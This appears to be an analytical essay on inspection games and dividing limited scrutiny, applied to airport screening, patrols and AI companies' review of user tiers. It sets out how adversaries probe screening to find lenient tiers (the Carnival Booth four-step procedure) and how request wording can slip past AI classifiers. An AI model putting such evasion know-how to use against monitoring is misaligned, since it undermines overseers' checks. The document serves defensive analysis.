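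Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect". It also works in the other direction, with the inspector's incentives changing the violation rate. If *D* doubles to 100 because the inspector earns more for each violation caught, the inspection rate stays at 25% and the violation rate halves to 1.25%. An authority that believed the model would therefore try to reduce violations by motivating inspectors rather than by changing penalties.

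### Objections to the paradox

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) argue in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that incentives generally do affect behavior in equilibrium, and that Tsebelis's result holds only under narrow conditions. One condition is that the change in payoffs must be small. With an 80% catch rate and a gain of 1, a penalty must be at least 0.25 to deter violations. If the penalty is 0.2, everyone violates even though the inspector checks every time. At 0.3, the mixed equilibrium exists and the violation rate is 2.5%. Changing the penalty therefore leaves the violation rate the same only if the change doesn't cross 0.25.

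Another condition is that the inspector has only a few distinct options, such as inspecting or not inspecting. If an authority can choose any level of effort, each extra inspection may cost more than the last because the authority has to pay overtime or hire less able staff. Suppose an extra inspection costs 1 when the inspection rate is 25% and 0.5 when it is 12.5%. A larger penalty still halves the inspection rate, but it now also lowers *c* from 1 to 0.5, so the violation rate halves too.

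*Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) objects that the two players' payoffs are often linked, especially in tax evasion. The evader's fine is income for the tax office, so a larger fine also makes inspection more rewarding. The game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues solve has this feature. Their inspector collects the fine and loses as much from an undetected violation as the violator gains, so *D* equals *g* + *F*. With an inspection cost of 0.1, raising *F* from 4 to 9 cuts the inspection rate from 25% to 12.5% and the violation rate from 2.5% to 1.25%.

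The Munich ticket inspectors work under the same kind of rule, since the operator keeps the fines. Avenhaus found that the rate of ticket checks was close to the equilibrium rate for the city's fares and fines. But in equilibrium the fines should cover the cost of the checks, so the model doesn't explain the shortfall that the city's treasurer complained about. Avenhaus thought one reason for the shortfall was that regular fare dodgers recognized the inspectors and got away in time, so the checks weren't really random.

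*Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds Tsebelis's game using findings mainly from British criminal justice. In the revised game, harsher punishment may reduce offending, though less reliably than rewarding people who stay within the law. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, defended the original result with two richer models, one in which neither side fully knows the other's payoffs and one in which the players have more than two options. In both, penalties still changed police behavior but not crime. The result therefore doesn't require full knowledge of payoffs or a limit of two options, but it does require that the inspector can react to the penalty and doesn't collect it.

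### Laboratory tests

Field studies have produced conflicting results on whether harsher punishment reduces crime, and they can seldom separate the effect of the penalty from that of other changes that accompany it. In a laboratory, researchers can set every payoff. Rauhut (*Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, 2009) tested the paradox this way with 196 students at the University of Leipzig.

Participants first earned money in a quiz. The computer then made half of them potential thieves and half inspectors for 30 rounds, and each round it regrouped them into sets of two thieves and two inspectors. Each thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one thief and earned 10 for finding a theft. A check never missed a theft. The punishment was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. Caught thieves kept the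 5 points they had gained, so their net loss was 1 or 20.

In equilibrium, thieves should steal half the time under either punishment, because *c* / *D* is 5 / 10. The inspection rate should be 5 / 6, or 83%, under the light punishment and 5 / 25, or 20%, under the heavy one. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) gives the results of the same experiment separately for sessions that began with light punishment and those that began with heavy. The ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

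| Punishment | Behavior | Predicted | Light punishment first | Heavy punishment first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | Theft | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| 6 points | Inspection | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| 25 points | Theft | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| 25 points | Inspection | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less when the punishment was heavy, as Tsebelis would expect, but theft fell as well. In *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, Rauhut (2006) reported that inspection fell by 15 percentage points, compared with a predicted 63, and theft fell by 21 points, compared with a predicted zero.

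The thieves' response made sense given how often the inspectors checked. If inspectors check 55% of the time, stealing under the light punishment earns 5 − 0.55 × 6 = 1.7 points on average. If they check 40% of the time, stealing under the heavy punishment loses 5 points on average. The inspectors adjusted too little, and they had less reason to be careful because a point was worth 2 cents to an inspector and 10 cents to a thief.

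Rauhut and Junker attribute the results to limited rationality. They simulated players who estimate the other side's behavior from experience and then choose the better option, with some randomness added. Without randomness, theft and inspection rates swung widely but averaged out at the equilibrium, and heavier punishment had no effect on theft. When about half of each decision was random, the simulation matched the human results well. They concluded that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. That is plausible, but they compared many levels of randomness and chose the one that fit. Thirty rounds may also be too few for people to learn the game, since Rauhut found that they learn it slowly.

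The results suggest that a penalty will probably help somewhat against people who act on rough impressions. They are less informative about a well-funded group that studies its target for months, or about an inspector with a large staff and good data.

*Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo and colleagues, 2014) compared fines for people who break the rules with bonuses for people who keep them. Standard theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. The reasoning is easiest to follow if the inspector collects the fines and pays the bonuses. A fine then makes each catch more valuable. A bonus makes it more expensive to inspect someone who has complied, so people have to violate more often before inspecting is worthwhile. In the running example, a bonus of 1 for everyone who passes an inspection would raise the violation rate from 2.5% to about 4.9%. In the experiment,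 fines deterred violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted.

### Announcing the inspection rate

The penalty paradox arises because the inspector cuts back when people obey. An inspector who can commit to an inspection rate in advance avoids this. In the running example, the inspector announces a rate of 26%, just above the equilibrium rate of 25%. A violator's expected payoff is now 1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.04, so everyone obeys. Over 1,000 occasions, the inspector spends 260 and suffers no violations. Without commitment, the inspector spent 250 and lost another 1,000 from the 20 successful violations.

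Announcing a rate of exactly 25% would leave people indifferent between obeying and violating. Maschler assumed in 1966 that they would then do what suits the inspector, and noted that if they didn't, a slightly higher rate would make them obey. Von Stengel credits Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir (1991) with replacing this assumption with an argument. If indifferent people violated, the inspector could always gain by raising the rate slightly, so no rate would be best and there would be no equilibrium. Indifferent people therefore obey in the only equilibrium.

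With commitment, penalties matter again, which is another of Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's objections to Tsebelis. Suppose the inspector can check only 20% of the time. At a penalty of 4, deterrence requires checking 25% of the time, so everyone violates. At a penalty of 9, it requires only 12.5%, so nobody does.

This works only if people believe the announcement, and the inspector has a reason to break it. Once everyone obeys, each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so the inspector is tempted to skip a few. If people come to suspect that the true rate is 20%, violating gives them an average payoff of 0.2, and they all start doing it. Von Stengel mentions a "roulette wheel" or another device that triggers inspections with a verifiable probability. If an AI company promised to review a certain share of conversations, an outside auditor could verify that it did.

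The inspector also needs to know roughly how much the people it wants to deter would gain from a violation. Deterring someone who would gain 3 instead of 1 requires an inspection rate of 3 / (0.8 × 7), or about 54%. If the inspector announces a rate of 26%, it deters people who would gain 1, but people who would gain 3 learn that a violation is worth the risk.

### What false alarms change

The example so far assumes that inspections never accuse an honest person. Suppose instead that 5% of inspections of honest people produce a false alarm, and that each false alarm costs the inspector 20 in complaints and lost business. Inspecting an honest person now costs 2 on average instead of 1. Violations must be more common for inspection to be worthwhile, so *q* rises from 2.5% to about 4.9%.

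False alarms also make honesty less attractive. If honest people flagged by mistake receive the full penalty of 4, each inspection lowers the expected payoff from obeying the rules by 0.2, and the equilibrium inspection rate rises from 25% to about 26%. The penalty deters only because it falls on the guilty more often than on the innocent, so a penalty of any size would deter nobody if the false-positive rate were as high as the catch rate.

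In Avenhaus's treaty model, false alarms have a larger effect because verification does not itself reduce the inspector's payoff. If there are no false alarms, the inspector has no reason to stop verifying, and the state complies when detection is good enough. Once false alarms are possible, verifying a compliant state can only lower the inspector's payoff, so the inspector prefers not to verify, and full compliance is no longer an equilibrium.

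Commitment also solves this problem. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector verifies every time and announces how many false alarms it will tolerate. Tolerating more of them allows a more sensitive test, and if the test is sensitive enough, the state gains nothing by violating. The inspector announces that it will tolerate as many false alarms as such a test requires, and the state complies. The inspector has to accept those false alarms to get compliance.

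Much the same applies to a cheap AI classifier, which already checks every request, so the company decides only how sensitive to make it. When *p* is 1 and false alarms hardly hurt honest users, deterrence requires a catch rate of at least *g* / (*g* + *F*). That is 80% if the penalty is a quarter of the gain and 20% if it is four times the gain. So if a company can impose a real penalty, such as closing a verified account, it can use a less sensitive classifier against people it can deter and block fewer harmless requests.

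### Spreading a few inspections over time

In Dresher's game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections, fewer than the number of days, and the inspectee can count them as they happen. The simplest case has two days and one inspection. The inspectee violates at most once, gaining 1 if the violation succeeds and losing 1 if it is caught. An inspection always catches a violation committed that day.

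Let *p* now be the chance that the inspector comes on the first day. Violating on the first day is worth (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*. If the inspectee waits and the inspector comes on the first day, the second day is safe and a violation earns 1. If the inspector doesn't come on the first day, he will certainly come on the second, so the inspectee obeys and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth *p*, and the two plans are equally good when *p* = 1/3. The inspectee also violates on the first day with probability 1/3. A violation succeeds four times in nine, the inspector catches one in the act one time in nine, and no violation occurs the other four times. The inspectee gains 1/3 on average.

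With three days and one inspection, the inspector should visit on the first, second and third days with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The inspectee's average gain rises to 1/2. The last day gets the most weight because after an early visit, the inspectee knows it can violate safely. A heavier penalty increases this bias because it discourages violating at once but not waiting. If the penalty for getting caught is 4 instead of 1, the probabilities become 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7. If getting caught only ends the game, all three days are equally likely.

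The inspectee gains a lot from being able to see the inspections. If the inspectee couldn't see visits in the two-day game, the inspector could reduce the inspectee's expected gain to zero by choosing each day with equal probability. Avenhaus makes the same point about inspections of nuclear sites, where the best schedule depends heavily on what the inspected state learns as the inspections proceed.

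Commitment also helps here, but it doesn't prevent every violation. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector publicly commits to the same probabilities, the inspectee obeys while any inspections remain and violates once they run out, so the inspector never catches a violation. In the two-day game, commitment reduces the chance of a successful violation from four in nine to one in three.

Von Stengel also extends the game to several violations with different rewards, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last one completes a bomb. If the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the best schedule depends only on how many days and inspections are left. The inspector doesn't need to know whether earlier violations succeeded, which is useful because inspectors rarely know what they have missed.

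## How should limited scrutiny be divided between tiers?

A company that can closely review only a fraction of its traffic has to decide how to divide that review between tiers. Putting most of it where the risk is highest is often right when the adversary is stuck in one tier. But when the adversary can move, heavy checks in one tier may just send them to another, so the company has to consider which tier they would rather attack.

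### If the adversary can't change tier

Suppose exactly one person in a group is a violator, and the inspector knows the probability *p*ᵢ that it is person *i*. A close check always reveals the violator. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), Press worked out how to spread the checks if the inspector picks people at random, one at a time, and keeps no record of whom it has cleared. Airport checkpoints are roughly like this, since a traveler cleared on Monday can be searched again on Friday.

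Let *x*ᵢ be the chance that any given check falls on person *i*, so that the *x*ᵢ add up to 1. If person *i* is the violator, finding them takes 1 / *x*ᵢ checks on average. Averaging over everyone who might be the violator gives the expected number of checks:

μ = Σ *p*ᵢ / *x*ᵢ

Shifting a tiny amount of checking, δ, from person *j* to person *i* lowers μ by about δ*p*ᵢ / *x*ᵢ² and raises it by about δ*p*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ². At the best division no such shift helps, so *p*ᵢ / *x*ᵢ² must be the same for everyone. Therefore *x*ᵢ is proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ, and the expected number of checks is (Σ√*p*ᵢ)².

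If one of 100 people is a violator and 10 of them together carry half the risk, each of those 10 has a 5% chance of being the violator, and each of the other 90 has about a 0.56% chance.

| Method | Share of checks on each high-risk person | Share on each other person | Checks needed if the violator is high-risk | Checks needed otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 1% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
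| Proportional to risk | 5% | 0.56% | 20 | 180 | 100 |
| Square root of risk | 2.5% | 0.83% | 40 | 120 | 80 |

Checking people in proportion to their risk is no better than ignoring risk. It finds a high-risk violator quickly, but it wastes many checks on high-risk people whom the inspector has already cleared. Under the square-root rule, someone nine times as risky gets only three times as many checks.

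*Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations* (Hoogstrate and Klaassen, 2013) extends the rule to checks that sometimes miss violators. If a check on person *i* detects a violator with probability *s*ᵢ, the best *x*ᵢ is proportional to √(*p*ᵢ / *s*ᵢ). Among equally risky people, those on whom the check works less well should therefore get more checks. If it detects only one violator in four in some group, members of that group should get twice as many checks as equally risky people on whom it always works.

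The square-root rule depends heavily on the inspector's lack of memory. An inspector who can rank the 100 people and work down the list needs 30.5 checks on average, and one who checks them in random order without repeats needs 50.5. Hoogstrate and Klaassen sort the possible assumptions into 16 models, and the rule appears only where the inspector can't choose the order and may pick the same person again. An AI company can usually do better than such an inspector, because it can rank accounts by risk and record which ones it has reviewed. But the record goes out of date if a thief takes over a cleared account or its owner starts to misuse it, so the company can't avoid repeat checks entirely.

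### One chance or many

Press later applied the rule to airports that can make only a fixed number of extra checks. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, pointed out that the formula can then give probabilities above one. With 50 checks for the 100 people above, each high-risk person would have a 50 × 2.5% = 125% chance of a check. Meng corrects this by always checking the ten high-risk people and applying the rule to everyone else. In this example, that leaves 40 checks for 90 people, or a 44% chance each.

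Meng's more damaging objection is that the average number of checks before capture is a sensible measure only if the violator keeps coming back and the inspector can accept the delay. Someone who plans to blow up a plane needs to get through only once. The inspector should then minimize the chance of escape on a single pass by checking the riskiest people first until the budget runs out. In Meng's example there are 880 passengers and 220 checks. Forty passengers have a 1% chance each of being the terrorist, 200 have a 0.25% chance each, and the other 640 share the remaining 10%. The terrorist escapes 75% of the time under uniform checking, 33.75% under the corrected square-root rule and 15% if the inspector starts with the riskiest.

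Many violations take more than one attempt but don't continue indefinitely. Meng derives the best probabilities for a violator who has to get past the inspector several times. The table shows the results of his formula for the group of 100, with 10 checks on each pass.

| Passes the violator needs | Chance of a check for each high-risk person | Chance for each other person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
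| 2 | 89% | 1% |
| 10 | 28% | 8% |
| 100 | 12% | 10% |

As the number of passes grows, the best division of scrutiny approaches uniform checking. Over many passes the inspector will almost certainly catch a high-risk violator anyway, so most of the remaining danger comes from people who are rarely checked. In Meng's airport example, the chance of escape after 20 passes is about 0.7% under the square-root rule and 0.3% under uniform checking.

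The best division therefore depends on how much an adversary can achieve with one success. If a single answer from an AI model could do grave harm, the company should concentrate its checks on the riskiest requests. If the adversary needs many answers, as in copying a model through its output, broad checks are better. The square-root rule is best for a persistent violator whom the inspector is bound to catch eventually, when only the number of checks needed matters.

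All of these results assume that the risk estimates are accurate and fixed. Meng acknowledged that terrorists might exploit any uneven division of checks. If the inspector always searches the ten riskiest people and never the other 90, a group planning an attack will send one of the 90.

### If the adversary chooses where to attack

Stackelberg security games account for this response. The defender, who corresponds to the inspector, first commits to protecting each target with some probability. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff.

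*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four targets and two guards, each of whom can protect one target at a time.

| Target | Attacker's payoff if guarded | Attacker's payoff if unguarded | Defender's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded | Best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 2 | −4 | +2 | −1 | −2 | 33% |
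| 3 | −4 | +4 | 0 | −3 | 50% |
| 4 | −5 | +10 | −2 | −10 | 67% |

At target 4, the attacker can expect 2/3 × (−5) + 1/3 × 10 = 0. The same calculation gives 0 at the other three targets, so the attacker does equally well at all four. Target 4 gets the most coverage because it is the most tempting, but it isn't always guarded. If the guards always stood at targets 3 and 4, the attacker would hit target 2 and gain 2 without risk. If every target had 50% coverage, the attacker would choose target 4 and gain 2.5 on average, while the defender would lose 6.

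The standard solution assumes, as Maschler did, that an attacker who is indifferent between targets chooses the one that is best for the defender. Here that is target 1, where the defender loses only 0.5 on average, compared with about 4.7 at target 4. Moving a little coverage from target 1 to the others is enough to make the attacker prefer target 1.

### How different can two tiers be?

An AI service with a standard tier and a trusted tier resembles a game with two targets, except that reaching one of them takes resources. The rule derived here is illustrative and uses invented numbers.

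Suppose a successful attack is worth *V* to the adversary and entering the trusted tier costs *k*. The cost might be forged documents, a stolen account or months spent building a clean record. Let *a*(standard) and *a*(trusted) be the catch probabilities, meaning the chance that the company stops an attack in each tier. A catch probability depends on how often the company checks as well as on how good the checks are. The adversary can expect

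*V* × (1 − *a*(standard)) in the standard tier

*V* × (1 − *a*(trusted)) − *k* in the trusted tier

The two are equal when

*a*(standard) − *a*(trusted) = *k* / *V*

The adversary does better to enter the trusted tier and attack there if the gap is wider than *k* / *V*, and to attack the standard tier if it is narrower.

The company also has a limited budget. Say it can afford an average catch probability of *A*, and a share *w* of its traffic is trusted. Combining the budget with the gap gives

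*a*(trusted) = *A* − (1 − *w*) × *k* / *V*

*a*(standard) = *A* + *w* × *k* / *V*

With *V* = 100, *k* = 20, 90% of traffic trusted and an average catch probability of 30%, the company should catch 28% of attacks in the trusted tier and 48% in the standard tier. The table compares this with two other divisions of the same budget.

| Catch probability, trusted | Catch probability, standard | Adversary's payoff, trusted | Adversary's payoff, standard |
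|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 50 | 70 |
| 28% | 48% | 52 | 52 |
| 25% | 75% | 55 | 25 |

If both tiers get equal scrutiny, the adversary attacks through the standard tier and expects a payoff of 70. The best division reduces that by *w* × *k*, here 0.9 × 20 = 18, to 52. Tiers therefore help most when the trusted tier is large and hard to enter. If only 10% of traffic were trusted, the reduction would be 2. In this example, making the gap in scrutiny too wide does less damage than having no gap. Lowering the catch probability by one point for the trusted 90% of traffic frees enough effort to raise it by nine points for the other 10%.

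The calculation assumes that the adversary knows both catch probabilities, makes one attempt, gains the same from success in either tier and pays no penalty if caught. It also assumes that each extra point of catch probability costs the company the same per request in both tiers. Some of these assumptions matter a great deal:

- **A more capable model in the trusted tier.** Companies often reserve their strongest cyber models for approved customers. If success there is worth 150 instead of 100, the best catch probabilities are 31% in the trusted tier and 17% in the standard tier. Trusted users then need the closer checks.
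- **A penalty for trusted users.** If someone caught in the trusted tier loses a further 50, perhaps because the company knows their real name, the best division is 27% and 60%. The adversary's expected payoff falls to 40.
- **A cheaper way in.** Someone who can steal a trusted account for 5 gains 67 on average if the company keeps the 28% and 48% division. The best gap against this thief is only five points.

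If a classifier assigns requests to tiers by their wording, *k* is whatever the adversary loses by making a request look harmless. That loss may be little more than a vaguer answer, and then *k* / *V* is small and the tiers should have similar catch probabilities. A demanding identity check can raise *k* enough to justify a wider gap between tiers.

### Screening games for airports

Some adversaries can't enter a lenient tier, whatever they do. Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, allow for this in the threat screening game, which they developed with the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The agency was screening about 800 million passengers a year and planned to match screening to each passenger's risk level and flight.

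In the game, the adversary chooses when to arrive, what category of passenger to pose as and how to attack. The adversary's type limits the choice of category. For example, someone the TSA rates as high-risk can't switch to the low-risk group but can still pick a flight. The chance of catching an attacker can therefore differ widely between risk levels, but within each level it should reflect how attractive each flight is as a target.

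Ordinary travelers matter too, because they use the same equipment. In one of the paper's examples, nine passengers pass a checkpoint with two kinds of screening, each able to handle six people. Every passenger needs at least one kind, so at most three can go through both. The screener decides at random who gets both, with probabilities that depend on each passenger's category.

The game is hard to solve because the number of possible assignments is so large. Sinha and colleagues put it above 10³³ in recent applications. Brown and colleagues first solve for the average number of passengers assigned from each category, which may be a fraction, such as 2.8 out of three. They then look for a random mixture of real assignments that matches those averages exactly or closely.

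In tests on randomly generated games, with 30 for each setting, screening by both risk level and flight gave better results than screening by risk level alone or treating everyone alike. In one game with five flights, the two simpler methods protected Flight 5 adequately but left Flight 3 vulnerable. The improvement is unsurprising, since a screener who can tell flights apart can always ignore the difference. How much finer categories would help at a real airport is unknown, because the tests used invented payoffs and no passenger data. The TSA was still evaluating the approach in 2018. *Solving Online Threat Screening Games* (2019) criticized the existing versions for fixing the screening strategy for each hour and for assuming that passengers arrive at a rate that keeps all the equipment in use.

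### What did evaluations of deployed systems measure?

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a security game since August 2007. Their program, ARMOR, schedules vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its eight terminals. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) collected the evidence on whether it works.

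In calculations using ARMOR's own model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six teams placed uniformly at random. The model uses payoffs that experts estimated and assumes that the attacker responds perfectly. When the researchers quadrupled the police's loss from a successful attack, the schedules for one and three checkpoints didn't change, and the schedule for two changed only slightly.

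Laboratory experiments tested the model's assumptions about behavior. Volunteers played a game about pirates guarding treasure and earned money according to how well they did. They saw the payoffs and all, part, or none of the guards' strategy. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform random ones in every condition. These results are better evidence than the calculation, though volunteers playing for small sums may not behave as terrorists would.

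At the airport itself, seven stops in January 2009 turned up firearms, which Taylor and colleagues call encouraging but "not conclusive". They give no comparable figures from before ARMOR. The airport had also increased its security budget and begun to run several checkpoints at once instead of one, so it would probably have found more firearms under any schedule. Deterrence is even harder to measure because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without the system.

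The US Coast Guard has used a similar system, PROTECT, to schedule boat patrols in the Port of Boston since April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (*PROTECT*, 2012) compared actual patrols before and after its introduction. Earlier patrols were frequent on one day of the week and rare on another, and the most valuable sites didn't consistently get the most visits. Under PROTECT, the weekly pattern disappeared and high-value sites got steady coverage. The Coast Guard reported the same improvements in its own account of the trial.

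Those records are good evidence that PROTECT changed the patrols as intended. Evidence about its effect on adversaries is weaker. A Coast Guard team playing attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported more illicit activity, with no documented reports before, although the Coast Guard had added no boats or staff. But crews received better patrol guidance at the same time, and An and colleagues describe no comparison port. More reports could also mean that crews were looking harder. For both systems, people who had helped build or run them wrote the evaluations.

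PROTECT, unlike ARMOR, also allows for attackers who make mistakes. It assumes that an attacker may choose any target but is more likely to choose a better one. In simulations, this made its schedules more robust when actual coverage differed from the plan by up to 10 or 20 percentage points. A schedule designed for a perfectly rational attacker leaves several targets equally weak, so a shortfall in coverage at any of them gives the attacker a better option. Likewise, in the two-tier example, if the catch probability in the trusted tier turns out to be 23% instead of 28%, an attack there is worth 57 instead of 52.

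### Can hit rates show whether the division is right?

A company rarely knows *V* or *k*, but it does know what its reviews find. In 2001, the economists Knowles, Persico and Todd proposed a test that uses only such findings. They wanted to know whether police in Maryland searched Black drivers' cars more often out of prejudice or because they expected to find more drugs. Their test compares hit rates, the share of searches that find something.

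In the basic inspection game, the equilibrium violation rate is *c* / (*bD*). An inspection finds a violation with probability *b* times that rate, so the hit rate is *c* / *D*. This rate is the same for every group if inspections cost the same and catching a violation is equally valuable. If searches of one group found drugs more often, officers who cared only about finds would search that group more, its members would carry drugs less often, and the hit rates would converge. A lower hit rate for one group would suggest that officers were searching its members even when they expected to find less. In the Maryland data, about a third of searches succeeded for both Black and white drivers, which the economists took as evidence against prejudice toward Black drivers. The rate for Hispanic drivers was much lower.

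An AI company could compare its tiers in the same way, using the share of reviewed conversations that turn out to be harmful. But the averages can be equal even when reviews are badly divided. Suppose the company reviews 200 conversations in each tier. In the standard tier, 100 have a 45% chance of being harmful and 100 have a 5% chance. In the trusted tier, 100 have a 30% chance and 100 have a 20% chance. Both hit rates are 25%. If the trusted tier also contains 100 unreviewed conversations with a 15% chance, the company would find about ten more harmful ones by reviewing those instead of the 5% group. It should therefore compare the yield of the last reviews in each tier, which the average doesn't reveal. Economists call this the inframarginality problem. Knowles, Persico and Todd avoid it by assuming that drivers respond to the risk of a search until, within each group, everyone the police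 might search is equally likely to be carrying drugs.

Hit rates should also differ between tiers when a successful attack does more harm through one than the other. If a successful attack through the trusted tier does four times as much harm as one through the standard tier, *D* is about four times as large there, and the hit rate should be about a quarter of the standard tier's. Equal rates would then mean the company was checking trusted users too little.

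A hit rate of zero can also be misleading. With catch probabilities of 28% and 48%, the two tiers are equally good to attack, so every adversary might stay in the standard tier. Reviews of trusted users would then find nothing, but cutting those reviews would make the trusted tier the better one to attack.

### Security games for AI oversight

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using Stackelberg security games to oversee AI. They apply the idea to three problems:

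- **Training data.** Some of the people who rate a model's answers may deliberately give bad ratings to distort its behavior. The defender chooses which ratings to audit.
- **Evaluation.** The defender divides a limited number of human and AI reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law. Errors may be more common in coding but more harmful in medicine.
- **Deployment.** The defender decides which model handles which task, knowing that an attacker will look for tasks assigned to weaker models.

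None of these is quite the problem of dividing scrutiny between tiers of users. Deployment comes closest, because the defender spreads limited protection over requests of different risk, but the defender chooses a model rather than a level of checking. The paper contains no experiments or worked example of an allocation. Its main evidence that the approach is practical comes from earlier systems such as ARMOR and PROTECT, which it credits with saving the US government more than $100 million. Lower costs and better schedules are benefits, but they don't show how many attacks the systems prevented.

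Kim and colleagues admit that attackers are unlikely to observe an auditing policy fully. They assume full observation anyway because a policy that works against a well-informed attacker should usually work against a less informed one. This is a reasonable precaution, but people who can't change tier, or don't know that tiers exist, won't exploit uneven coverage. Against them, the company would catch more by concentrating on the riskiest requests. Kim and colleagues also use the "attacker" to represent ordinary model failures. These failures don't move to wherever the checks are weakest, so planning as if they did may put reviewers in the wrong places.

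The paper describes several unsolved problems. A defender needs estimates of the harm each kind of failure would cause, and these change as models and adversaries do. Human and AI reviewers make different mistakes, and there is no standard way to represent both in one game. There is also no fixed list of targets like the eight airport terminals the Los Angeles police could list, because people bring a language model an open-ended range of tasks, and some failures appear only when several models work together.

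## Can adversaries find the low-scrutiny tier by probing?

The security games in the previous section assume that attackers know how closely the defender guards each target. AI companies keep most of those details secret, so an adversary who wants the lenient tier has to look for it. They can probe by making trial attempts to learn which tier they are in or what the checks catch. The best-known argument that probing works concerns airport security.

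### The Carnival Booth argument

In 1999, US airports began using the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which compared each passenger's ticket purchases with a secret profile of terrorists. It flagged the passengers with the highest scores on each flight, plus a few at random. At first, only flagged passengers' checked bags got extra attention, but after September 11, 2001, the passengers could also face questions, a bag search or a body search.

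Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argued that terrorists could beat CAPS without ever seeing the profile, because passengers notice when they get extra attention. Their title compares the system to a fairground stall where anyone can step up and see whether they win. A terrorist group would proceed in four steps:

1. It sends a member on a flight with no weapon and no plan to do harm, and notes whether CAPS flags them.
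2. If CAPS flags that member, the group sends another.
3. It repeats these trips until it finds someone whom CAPS consistently passes over.
4. It sends that person on the real attack.

Suppose an airport can search 8% of passengers closely. A close search catches a terrorist 75% of the time and the standard check 25% of the time, figures that Chakrabarti and Strauss chose for illustration. If the airport picks all 8% at random, it catches 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29% of terrorists. CAPS instead picks 6% by score and 2% at random. If *C* is the chance that the profile flags a terrorist, CAPS catches

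0.75 × (0.02 + *C*) + 0.25 × (0.98 − *C*) = 26% + *C* / 2

CAPS therefore beats random selection only if *C* is above 6%. A group that could probe forever would reduce *C* to zero, which would lower its chance of getting caught to 26%.

By the same formula, if the profile flags half of the terrorists who don't probe, CAPS catches 51% of them, 22 points better than random selection. Against a group that has probed perfectly, it does three points worse than random selection. On these numbers, CAPS would catch more terrorists overall unless more than 88% of them probed first. But the groups that probe may also be the ones that plan the deadliest attacks.

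Real groups can't probe forever, so Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated how many trips would be enough. They drew passengers' scores, out of 100, from bell-shaped distributions. Terrorists averaged 50 and other people 30 in a moderately good profile, and 70 and 20 in a very good one. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each profile and number of trips. When a group required four trips in a row without a flag, CAPS did worse than random selection. With six trips, the scores no longer helped, and the quality of the profile made little difference.

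A better profile does make a suitable member harder to find. Under the very good profile, only about one terrorist in six would score below the usual cutoff for being flagged, compared with about seven in ten under the moderate one. The simulated groups could try as many members as they needed without penalty, so the results don't reflect the added difficulty.

The argument therefore holds only if the group has many members and their ratings are independent, so that a flag on one doesn't make a flag on the next more likely. A member's rating must also stay much the same between the trial and the attack, and trials must take little effort and carry little risk.

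Chakrabarti and Strauss thought all of this was realistic. Police had no reason to arrest an unarmed passenger just for a high score. The Justice Department reviewed the profile only periodically, so the profile probably stayed the same for long periods. Recent terrorism suspects had varied backgrounds. Newsweek had also reported that the September 11 hijackers rehearsed on the same flights they later seized.

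### When probing puts an attacker off

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied with a model that includes deterrence. It uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *C* | Chance that the system rates a terrorist as high-risk |
| *r* | Share of low-risk passengers whom the airport picks at random for a closer search |
| *p*₁ | Chance that standard screening catches a terrorist |
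| *p*₂ | Chance that the closer search, which includes standard screening, catches a terrorist |
| *T* | Deterrence threshold, the lowest chance of success at which the group still attacks |

High-risk passengers always get the closer search. An attack succeeds with probability

(1 − *C*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *p*₁) + (*C* + (1 − *C*)*r*)(1 − *p*₂)

The first part covers attackers who get only standard screening, and the second covers those who get the closer search.

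In Martonosi and Barnett's example, standard screening catches a lone terrorist 20% of the time and a closer search catches him 85% of the time. The system has a 60% chance of rating him high-risk, and there are no random searches. He attacks only if his chance of success is at least 25%. Without a trial run, that chance is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 15% = 41%, so he attacks.

If he makes a trial run first, there is a 60% chance that the airport searches him closely. He then knows an attack would succeed only 15% of the time, so he gives up. Otherwise he knows his chance is 80%, and he goes ahead. His overall chance of success is 0.4 × 80% = 32%. Probing lowers it by nine points because he no longer makes the attacks that would have slipped through the closer search.

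The result depends on the threshold. Putting other values of *T* into the same example gives:

| Attacker's threshold *T* | Success without probing | Success with probing |
|---|---|---|
| 15% or less | 41% | 41% |
| Above 15%, up to 41% | 41% | 32% |
| Above 41%, up to 80% | 0% | 32% |
| Above 80% | 0% | 0% |

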